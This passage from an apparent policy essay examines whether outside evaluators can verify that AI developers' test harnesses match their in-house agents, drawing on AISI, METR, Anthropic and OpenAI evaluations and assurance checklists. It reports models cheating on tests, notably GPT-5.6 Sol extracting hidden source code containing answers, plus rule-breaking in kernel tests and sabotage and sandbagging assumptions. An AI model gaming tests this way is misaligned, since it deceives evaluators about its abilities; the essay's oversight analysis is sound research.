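A tester can also make each attempt longer. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, reran some of their private cyber tests with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar so that the models could benefit from the larger budgets. AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

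AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling of the token budget. If the same rate held in the invented example, the test agent would rise from 20% to the 40% threshold with about 13 times the token budget and no change to the harness. The expense is not a serious obstacle for a developer, since AISI's runs cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. For cyber tasks, an outsider should therefore be as concerned about the staff's token budget as about their tools.

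The gains continue beyond 50 million tokens. OpenAI reports that in another AISI evaluation, on cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If a test harness is shown to match the in-house agent at 10 million tokens, outsiders therefore learn little about what staff could do with 100 million.

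AISI also publishes figures that it acknowledges understate what models can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness so that it can compare results over several years, although this lowers the estimates. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. In OpenAI's scheme, these figures support a comparison between models but not an inability claim.

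How far this extends beyond cyber is uncertain. AISI notes that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software engineering tasks. Longer runs may help less in biology, where an agent cannot quickly check most of its ideas.

For the strongest models, cyber evaluations largely no longer need a harness that matches the in-house agent, because the models now succeed, and a success shows the capability whichever harness was used. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. A hidden harness matters more where developers still cite a model's failures as evidence that it lacks a capability, as Anthropic did in September 2026 for novel biological weapons and automated AI research.

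### How much the harness changes a score

A single missing feature can lower a result. The GPT-5.5 system card describes OpenAI's own cyber ranges, which are 15 simulated attack scenarios. OpenAI runs each scenario 16 times and counts it as a pass if the model succeeds at least once. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15. In its playbook, OpenAI reports that the model does better on these ranges when the harness uses compaction, though it shows the size of the gain only in a chart. It concludes that a harness without compaction would under-elicit some models. Compaction is now a standard part of Codex, so any tester can use it. But a developer's staff may have an equally useful feature that is not yet on sale, and testers would have no reason to suspect that they lacked it.

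The harness made a larger difference on CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. The team that runs the benchmark had built a standard harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then got much better results with Claude Code, and the team measured 78% when it checked. Correcting errors in the grading raised the score to 95%. Those errors had gone unnoticed because weaker agents, including those held back by the harness, rarely got far enough to trigger them.

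The older Opus 4.1 had shown the opposite pattern, scoring 51% in CORE-Agent and almost ten points less in Claude Code. The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. Either explanation is a problem for outside testers, because developers can train a model to suit a harness that only they have, and an unchanged test harness that worked well for one model can hinder the next.

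Other benchmarks show similar gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores varied by less than one point across harnesses. Running Claude in a competitor's harness puts it at a disadvantage, but an outside tester who uses one harness for every developer's models may be doing much the same.

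Several careful comparisons, however, found little or no difference. In February 2026 METR examined the complaint that its generic harnesses must be weaker than commercial ones. It used two of them. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. Triframe has one subagent advise, others propose actions and others rate the proposals before the agent acts. METR ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, and compared the length of task each pairing could handle. It then resampled the results many times to see how much of the difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

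METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate. The transcripts suggested another explanation. GPT-5 in Codex would end by offering the user further help, although there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan after it had stopped making sense. People mostly watch these products as they work, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. A shipped harness may therefore be weaker than a plain loop for unattended work, and OpenAI's Codex floor may be lower than it sounds. But the finding covers only two models and two commercial harnesses, so it is poor evidence about a private harness built for unattended research. METR also doubted that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex would have more than doubled the task length, but a much smaller gain could still move a model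 over a threshold.

Larger studies of coding agents agree that changing the harness often has little effect on success rates. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness figure implies that the harnesses' average success rates typically differed from the overall mean by less than three percentage points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of zero to eight points between harnesses running the same model, and only the largest gap was clearly larger than chance would explain.

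Both studies found bigger differences in cost. Vats and Golev report that one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. This only makes testing more expensive if the budget is generous, but on a tight budget the less efficient harness runs out of tokens before it finishes and so solves fewer tasks. A tester with a slightly inferior harness and a small budget could therefore get a far lower score than these studies suggest.

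The comparison closest to automated AI research is in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which gave three models long research and development tasks. GPT-5.5 and Kimi each ran in Claude Code, their own developer's harness and the open-source OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.7 ran in only two harnesses, because Claude Code is its developer's own. When each model kept its best result from three runs, changing the harness moved its score by at most 0.035. The average over the three runs moved more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi. This pattern is consistent with retries helping a less reliable harness reach a similar best score. It is also somewhat reassuring about unseen harnesses, because it suggests that a few runs in one competent public harness capture most of the performance that another would.

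Outsiders could run all the harnesses in these studies, though, and many share the same basic loop, so small differences among them are weak evidence about an unusual private design. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a more directly relevant result. The model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs heavy calculations on a chip. Its best speedup was 190 times in the standard test harness and 427 times in an experimental one.

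Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The model therefore fell just short of the 8-hour mark with the standard harness and went well past the 40-hour mark with the experimental one. Anthropic wrote that this "suggests some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning that the model could do more than its usual tools allowed. This is the clearest published case of a developer's unreleased harness outperforming its own test harness on a task relevant to a danger threshold. But it covers only one task, and both figures are the best of several runs. Anthropic does not describe the experimental harness alongside the result. It also reports that the model broke the rules in two parts of a kernel test, but does not say whether that affected either figure.

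The gap did not affect any decision at the time, because both results cleared the test's formal threshold of 100 and Anthropic had stopped relying on automated tests to rule out the capability. It relied chiefly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on its harness and tools. That is the right comparison for this threat model, because it accounts for the harness that staff will soon have as well as the one they have now. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do the job already. Anthropic followed up with the last five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent, and found that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as none out of 16. Several respondents thought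 the model had enough raw ability for the work but was held back by its harness, tools and grasp of context. They expected these problems to take significant effort to fix.

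## Why outsiders cannot make the comparison

Anthropic could compare two harnesses on the kernel test because it had both of them. An outsider who wants to check a parity claim may have the test harness, or a description of it, but has nothing to set beside it. The argument that outsiders cannot judge such claims has four premises:

1. A harness can change a test result by enough to matter.
2. The in-house harness may be materially stronger than the test harness on the relevant tasks.
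3. Outsiders cannot run or inspect the in-house harness.
4. What developers publish about it does not settle how strong it is.

The conclusion is about what outsiders can know, so it could hold even if every developer's test harness were excellent. It also assumes that outsiders have no good indirect evidence of a harness's strength. That assumption needs as much checking as the premises, because people often judge things they can't inspect by their effects.

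### Objections to the premises

The first premise matters much less when a model is far below the danger threshold than when it is near it, where a gain of a few points could change the conclusion. In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a human expert that long. METR was worried about models that could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or keep themselves running outside human control, and it judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon could do neither. A hidden harness would have had to lengthen the horizon more than sevenfold to reach 20 hours, and none of the studies that compared public harnesses found gains that large.

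One objection to the second premise is that a company selling coding agents has good commercial reason to put its best harness into the product, since customers can leave for a competitor's. This makes large gaps less likely, but a harness may cost too much for ordinary customers or depend on the company's own systems, and a tool that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a secret. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for a similar reason, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports Anthropic's plan to keep Model 2 in-house. That plan concerns a model and not a harness, so it shows only that a company may keep a product in-house despite the commercial reason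 to sell it.

Another objection to the second premise is that developers build in-house tools to work alongside staff, so these tools may do badly in unattended tests, as METR suspected of Codex. But staff also leave agents to work alone, as in the zeta function project, and a harness built for such runs would probably do well in tests too.

The third premise is not true of every outsider. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models, so they did not run the in-house agents built on them.

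More ordinary evaluations give outsiders less access. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also had ten business days of access through an API, which lets a tester's own software send requests to a model. Testers can use their own harness through an API, but they don't get the developer's. The third premise therefore describes current access agreements, and a developer could make it false by signing a different agreement.

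As for the fourth premise, a good description can be enough to rebuild a simple harness, such as the Anthropic engineer's script for running several copies of Claude. A large harness is harder to rebuild because its performance may depend on the exact wording of prompts and on many small settings. A reader also can't tell from a description what its author left out.

### The Claude Opus 5 system card

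Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much a developer may disclose. Its section on automated AI research includes results from six tests but mentions the harness for only one, the kernel task, in a note that reads "standard scaffold". It refers readers to the earlier Opus 4.6 card for a detailed description of the tasks. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic discloses more, for example about ExploitBench, a test in which the model tries to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser.

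| Detail | AI research tests | ExploitBench | RNA design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | "Standard scaffold" for the kernel task, nothing for the rest | The benchmark authors' own, with Anthropic's changes listed | An isolated environment with a graphics processor and standard scientific software; no control loop described |
| Budget per attempt | Not stated | 300 turns | One million tokens |
| Time limit | Not stated | 12 hours, with 30 minutes per tool call | Two hours of tool use |
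| Number of attempts | Not stated | Five per flaw | Eight |

Anthropic measured the effect of one feature of the ExploitBench harness. In some runs, the harness prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, which raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 possible steps towards a full exploit. Anthropic also says that it did not use a custom harness designed to improve scores, which is useful for readers to know because a better harness might raise them.

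The section on AI research has no comparable statement. Opus 5 achieved a 449-fold speedup of the kernel in the standard harness, slightly more than the 427-fold speedup Opus 4.6 achieved in Anthropic's experimental harness. Anthropic gives no result for Opus 5 in the experimental harness, so readers can't tell whether the gap between the harnesses has closed or grown. They also can't rule out that Anthropic improved the standard harness in the meantime.

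These omissions have a fair defence, since Opus 5 passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but two tasks in the full set, and Anthropic no longer relies on the results to make its case. The harness could still matter for the two tasks where the model fell short. In one, the model had to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and it passed 81% of the complex tests, below the 90% threshold.

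Anthropic relies on its staff's daily use of the model and on internal measures of how much AI speeds up research, only some of which it publishes, "for competitive reasons". It also argues that if Opus 5 were a big practical advance on Mythos 5, its usage data would show more staff taking it up. This evidence concerns the in-house agent, but in the card's section on AI research Anthropic doesn't identify the harness the staff used, how many of them used it or what they tried. Readers therefore can't examine Anthropic's judgement, though they could partly examine the test it replaces.

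### Comparing the test harness with a shipped agent

Outsiders can at least run the agents that developers sell. If a shipped agent clearly outperforms the test harness with the same model, the test was too weak, because the developer's staff can use the shipped agent too. If the shipped agent does worse, outsiders learn little about a harness that only staff have.

METR made this check for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse. The comparison is rough because METR could not run all the harnesses on exactly the same tasks. METR concluded that similar changes to the harness were unlikely to alter its findings, which is reasonable for harnesses like the ones it tried.

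An invented example shows how little a reassuring result is worth on its own. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance of a material hidden gap, meaning that the in-house harness is better than the test harness by enough to matter. The outsider then runs the shipped agent, and it fails to beat the test harness. If there is no gap, this happens 90% of the time (in the other 10%, the shipped agent comes out ahead by luck). If there is a gap, it still happens 70% of the time, because whatever makes the in-house harness better is usually missing from the product. By Bayes' rule,

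$$P(\text{gap}\mid\text{shipped agent does not win})=\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.9}=\frac{0.21}{0.84}=0.25 .$$

The estimate falls only from 30% to 25%. If the shipped agent had won, it would have risen to 56% on the same figures, and to nearly 100% if the win had been too large to be luck.

The check is stronger if developers tend to ship what they have. For a shipped agent's defeat to bring the estimate down to 5%, that defeat would have to occur only about 11% of the time when a gap exists, which would mean that nearly every improvement that matters reaches customers before the test. Someone who fully accepts the commercial objection can therefore take a lot of comfort from the defeat, but would not have been very worried about a gap before the test.

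### Extrapolating from models already tested

A tester can also allow for what it can't see. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it projected how long a time horizon OpenAI's models might have by April 2026. It resampled its past results many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It then moved the model's measured ability back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using something equally capable in-house before the release, which added 60 days of progress to every later date on the projection. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting range gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR adopted 20 hours as an upper bound that would cover most reasonable ways of doing the calculation.

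The size of the allowance depends on how fast models improve. METR considered two trends, one in which the time horizon doubles every seven months and one in which it doubles every four. Sixty days of progress would lengthen a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes by about 22% on the slower trend, to roughly 3 hours 17 minutes, and by about 41% on the faster one, to roughly 3 hours 48 minutes. A private harness that doubled the horizon would equal four to seven months of progress, far more than the allowance covers by itself. Going from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours adds another factor of about 1.5, and the worst case was already cautious.

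METR chose the 60 days before it had any information from OpenAI on the subject. It later became more confident in the 20-hour bound because of confidential information, which outsiders can't assess. The 60 days also allowed for an earlier internal model, not a better harness. If staff had a harness that always multiplied the horizon by the same amount, a trend measured in METR's harness would have the right slope but be too low throughout. If the in-house harness improved faster than METR's, the slope would be wrong too. METR also warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or a very large increase in computing could break the trend.

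Benchmark results can also err in the other direction, by overstating ability. METR finds that agents usually do better on its software tasks than in messier real work. It mentions agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes in stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real ability. This overestimate might offset the underestimate from a somewhat weak harness, but nobody has shown that the two errors are the same size.

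An allowance counted in days suits a model that will eventually go on sale, but not Anthropic's Model 2, which will have no release date to show how far ahead it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that when METR included internal models in its measure of Anthropic's progress, the estimated rate since October 2025 rose to about 1.9 times the previous rate, compared with about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic system card. The change is modest, and the lower figure falls within the 95% confidence interval that Bot Mutiny gives for the higher one (1.5 to 2.8). For this company and this measure, released models gave a fair picture of the pace of progress, even though they left out the company's most capable systems.

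### Published feats, failures and leaks

When a developer announces that an internal agent has proved a theorem or found a flaw in a cipher, outsiders learn that the agent can do at least that. If testers had earlier reported that the same model failed at comparable work, the announcement would show that their test was weak. But developers decide what to announce, and the published feats are mostly in mathematics, where a success is easy to verify and safe to publish. A company whose agent was unusually good at designing pathogens would have strong reasons not to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is poor evidence that an agent lacks a capability.

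Anthropic sometimes publishes in-house failures too. The Opus 5 card describes giving a model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design campaign. It had to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. One run dropped the requirement to avoid binding the second protein and produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced nothing and was silent for its last eight hours. Anthropic says the model kept getting stuck in elaborate checks of its own work.

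The experiments differed only in the model and, for Opus 5, the effort setting, so they are reasonable evidence that Mythos 5 was better in that setup, but weaker evidence of what Opus 5 could do in a different one. A harness that detected when a check had run for hours and prompted the model to move on might have saved both runs. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for expert researchers with long experience of such models.

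A leak that included the harness's code could in principle be the best evidence. An outsider could run the harness with a released model and measure the difference directly. The result would go out of date as soon as the staff changed the harness, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might be unable to use it. More often, a leak would be someone's description of an impressive tool, with no measurements and no way to check it. That is enough to justify asking the developer questions, but not to establish the size of any gap.

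### Staff surveys and the February risk report

The staff who use an in-house agent every day should know the most about it. This is why Anthropic relied so heavily on a survey of 16 employees in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined this argument with evidence the public did not have. Anthropic supplied an internal review of its own report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions, and details of its conversations with respondents. In correspondence, it added an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes.

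The survey's wording was a problem. On the crucial question of whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

METR also thought the framing might lower the answers. The survey began by telling staff that it would help decide whether to rule out a danger level, and the table containing the crucial question covered abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of those conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was fifteen answers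 below 50% and one unknown.

METR's own controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity led it to doubt that people judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical that staff could estimate the upper limit of what better elicitation would draw from a model they had not used for long. This criticism applies to harnesses in particular, because staff may know how well the agent works in today's harness but still judge poorly what next month's would add. METR also objected to the logic, because a model that can't completely replace researchers might still do all the engineering and experiments while people choose the direction, and that alone could speed up AI progress enormously.

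METR concluded that the report's evidence was "inadequate to establish" the report's conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It still agreed with the conclusion, for reasons from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model was not capable enough, and Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research.

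The second reason is good evidence about a released model, because anyone could have tried it in any harness. It is much weaker evidence about the same model in a harness that only Anthropic has, and no evidence about a model that Anthropic never releases. METR could use public experience to make up for a weak argument about Opus 4.6, but nobody could do this for Model 2.

### The August risk report

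METR published the February review on May 8, 2026, and its review of the August report on November 5. It had far more information for the second review. The February review relied on a supplementary document, correspondence and some material from an earlier project. For the later one, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data, as part of METR's eleven-week assessment inside the company. According to METR's account, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing used in training, and forecasts for a future model.

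The publication terms had also changed. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". So METR had learned more than in the spring, but the public could check a smaller share of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

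METR's verdict changed too. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". In the spring, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but faulted the evidence. Now it had better evidence and was less sure that Anthropic had judged the threshold correctly.

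The two versions of the August report bear on the fourth premise. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not have learned from it how close the guess was to 2 or how unsure Anthropic was. If a developer can leave out this much when summarizing a single number, it can also leave a great deal out of a short description of a harness.

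Neither review compared Anthropic's test harnesses with its in-house ones. The autumn assessment instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR put the rate on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. For automated AI research, this approach partly avoids relying on the parity claim, because an in-house agent that was far better than the tests suggested should eventually speed up progress, whatever harness it ran in. But it depends on estimating how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess for that share as perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. The approach would also reveal a strong in-house research agent only after the agent had been at work for some time. There is no similar measure for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a developer's pace of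 research would not show that its agents had become much better at either.

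## Written assurances from developers

An evaluator who can't run a developer's in-house harness can ask the developer for a written assurance about it. In the assurance, the developer states facts that the evaluator cannot observe, for example that it has not withheld any stronger in-house tool from the people testing its model. Giving the assurance takes little effort, and the developer does not have to explain how its tools work. METR has asked for such statements since its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025.

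### METR's checklists

METR spent three weeks evaluating the reasoning version of GPT-5 and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of background facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises some of the answers, including that there were no "elicitation techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve performance". According to the card, the background information gave METR much more confidence in its conclusions than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) likewise credits the checklist with increasing its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Readers saw only the summary, and Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language from its public report and that no redaction affected its conclusions.

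METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. METR could publish the list but not Anthropic's answers. One assumption was that METR's access and information were reasonably sufficient for "eliciting performance comparable to the highest performance observed from the model internally". Another was that the model had no known capabilities "accessible only through some means that have not been shared with METR", such as specific tools. A third covered surprising innovations, such as a scratchpad shared by many instances of the model.

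These questions are stricter than the answer OpenAI gave in August because they cover the best performance anyone at the company has seen, not only drastic improvements.

In November 2025 METR published a fuller summary of OpenAI's assurances, this time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI stated | In the August summary |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or make the evaluation misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities, and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The same |
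| The model's ability to sandbag or tamper was unlikely to be a large jump over existing models | The capabilities METR measured fit the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning traces harder to monitor than METR would assume | The same in substance |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the core results, and OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | The same on evidence, but no such techniques or tools were known |
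| The model had no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and allowed it no security-critical functions without some human oversight | Absent |
| The assumptions behind METR's 20-hour upper bound were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | Absent |

The August summary gave only examples, so OpenAI may have answered more questions than it shows. The fourth row is useful even if the in-house harness is stronger than the test harness, because an agent without access to critical systems has less opportunity to do damage. The last row records that OpenAI supplied information, including on METR's 60-day allowance for earlier internal use, but readers can't see what it said.

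METR received an early version of the model on November 4 and sent the checklist on Wednesday, November 5. OpenAI answered "the most critical portions" on Monday, November 10, and told METR the next day which version was final. On November 12, it warned that a bug might have affected that version's results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR's timeline shows no further answers after the warning. The bug may have had no bearing on the assurances, but the warning shows that a developer's knowledge of its own model can change within days.

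METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed for the assessment that they were true. Several of its checks depended on those statements, including the check on whether it had missed an important elicitation technique.

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from in-house agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used AI. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the pilot's questionnaire and supplied a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors".

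The guide addresses a real problem, since METR had got poor results from Codex in November. Good instructions make a tester less likely to underrate the shipped agent, but they do not show how that agent compares with the one OpenAI's staff use. METR's summary of the June evaluation lists the questionnaire answers among the materials METR received, but does not reproduce them or give a separate result for Codex.

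Information from OpenAI mattered more in June because METR's own measurement had largely failed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. An assurance for this kind of evaluation should therefore also cover the harness the developer used to produce its own scores.

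### What the assurance on internal tools leaves open

OpenAI gave METR more detail in November than METR published, so the private answers may have been more precise. Readers have only the summary, which says that OpenAI had shared any techniques or tools "known to drastically improve performance".

It is unclear whose knowledge a developer's assurance covers. The person who completed the checklist may have known less than the evaluation team, which may have known less than an engineer with a private script. Nobody can know a tool's effect until someone has built and tested it, either. In its October review of Anthropic's report, METR thought it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably do many hour-long software tasks in a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples. Opus 4's system card had no results from such a harness. If nobody at Anthropic had tried one, the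 company could truthfully have said that it knew of no such gain. METR did not think that success in such a harness would be strong evidence of a sabotage risk, because the harness would be impractical and the model would still be far from dangerous.

"Drastically" has no agreed measure either. It was a reasonable word for METR's main conclusion in November, which only a very large gain would have overturned. It was less suitable for the forecast for the next six months, because a harness that lengthened horizons by 50% would have raised METR's worst case to its 20-hour upper bound. An engineer could sincerely call such a gain useful but not drastic.

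The summary does not specify which tasks performance has to improve on. A developer that judged its tools by their average effect on coding tasks might leave out a harness that greatly helped with one dangerous task. It might also leave out a harness that only lowered the cost of completing a task, although staff could spend the savings on longer runs.

A developer might reasonably say it had "shared" a tool with METR if it had described the tool in a call, sent the code, or provided a working copy. Only a working copy would let METR start measuring the tool's effect straight away, and the measurement would still take time.

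The summary also gives no date for the assurance and mentions no duty to correct it. OpenAI answered on November 10, and METR published its report on November 19. If an engineer had finished a much better harness on November 11, the answer would have been true when OpenAI gave it but out of date when the report was published.

A developer could sign this text in good faith while a material gap remained. In a hypothetical case, a safety manager has five days to answer the question and asks the evaluation team. That team knows of one unreleased harness, which adds three points to coding scores, and doesn't consider the gain drastic. Another team has built a harness for network security work that raises the model's success rate from 20% to 45%, as in the earlier example. That team regards it as an ordinary internal script and has never compared it with an evaluator's harness. The manager signs,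 unaware that the security team's agent is over the 40% danger threshold.

### A tighter assurance

A more useful assurance would report a comparison that the developer had run. The wording below is a model with invented figures:

> On March 3, the Company ran Model A on 200 network attack tasks, once per task in the evaluator's harness and once per task in the strongest harness that Company staff had used for such work in the previous 90 days. The evaluator chose the tasks after the Company had named its harness. Each attempt had a budget of 50 million tokens, at least as much as staff normally allow. Model A completed 48 tasks in the in-house harness and 42 in the evaluator's. With 95% confidence, the in-house harness's advantage on tasks of this kind is no more than 10 percentage points. To identify the strongest harness, the Company asked every team that uses agents for security work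 and searched its shared code. The annex lists the harnesses the Company considered, any it did not test, and any data, permissions or larger budgets that staff have and the evaluator lacks. The Chief Technology Officer is responsible for this statement. For the next six months, the Company will tell the evaluator within five working days if it finds an error here, or learns of a harness or a change to Model A that could raise the advantage above 10 points. All staff can read this statement and may contact the evaluator about it in confidence.

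The tolerance is 10 points because an advantage of that size would not change the decision that depends on the test. The evaluator's harness succeeded on 21% of the tasks, so an in-house agent that did 10 points better would score 31%, still below a threshold of 40%. A cautious evaluator would also allow for chance error in the 21%. If the harness had scored 35%, the same tolerance would have been useless, because the in-house agent could have scored up to 45% and crossed the threshold.

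The comparison also needs enough attempts. If both harnesses truly succeed 20% of the time, each needs about 200 independent attempts for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point advantage with 95% confidence. Ruling out a five-point advantage would take about 800 attempts each. AISI reported an average of roughly $10 a run for its cyber tests. At that rate, the two comparisons would cost about $4,000 and $16,000. Running both harnesses on the same tasks should reduce the number of attempts needed. Biology tasks would cost far more if people had to grade the answers.

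The choice of tasks is harder to settle. If the developer chooses the tasks, it can pick ones on which the two harnesses do equally well. If the evaluator supplies its real test, the developer sees private tasks and may later train on them, even by accident. The evaluator could hold back most of its tasks and release a random sample for the comparison. The parties could define the budget using the list in OpenAI's playbook, which asks evaluators to report turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost.

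The tighter wording would tell an evaluator much more. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance of a material gap. If every developer without a gap would sign the vague text, and so would 80% of developers with one, a signature lowers the estimate only to 26%. Now suppose that a developer signs the tighter text only if the comparison supports it. A developer with no gap would pass about 80% of the time, and one with a gap of 10 points or more at most 5% of the time. After a signature, the chance of a gap is at most

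$$\frac{0.3\times0.05}{0.3\times0.05+0.7\times0.8}\approx 0.026 .$$

That figure of under 3% assumes the developer tested its strongest harness and reported the result honestly. If one in five developers that had a gap signed anyway, a signature would still leave about a 10% chance of a gap.

### Liability, certification and staff

Developers make honest mistakes in written assurances often enough to matter. In its checklist answers for the October 2025 review, Anthropic said that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its motives. A specific follow-up question from METR, without any threat of punishment, was enough to make Anthropic investigate further. It found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

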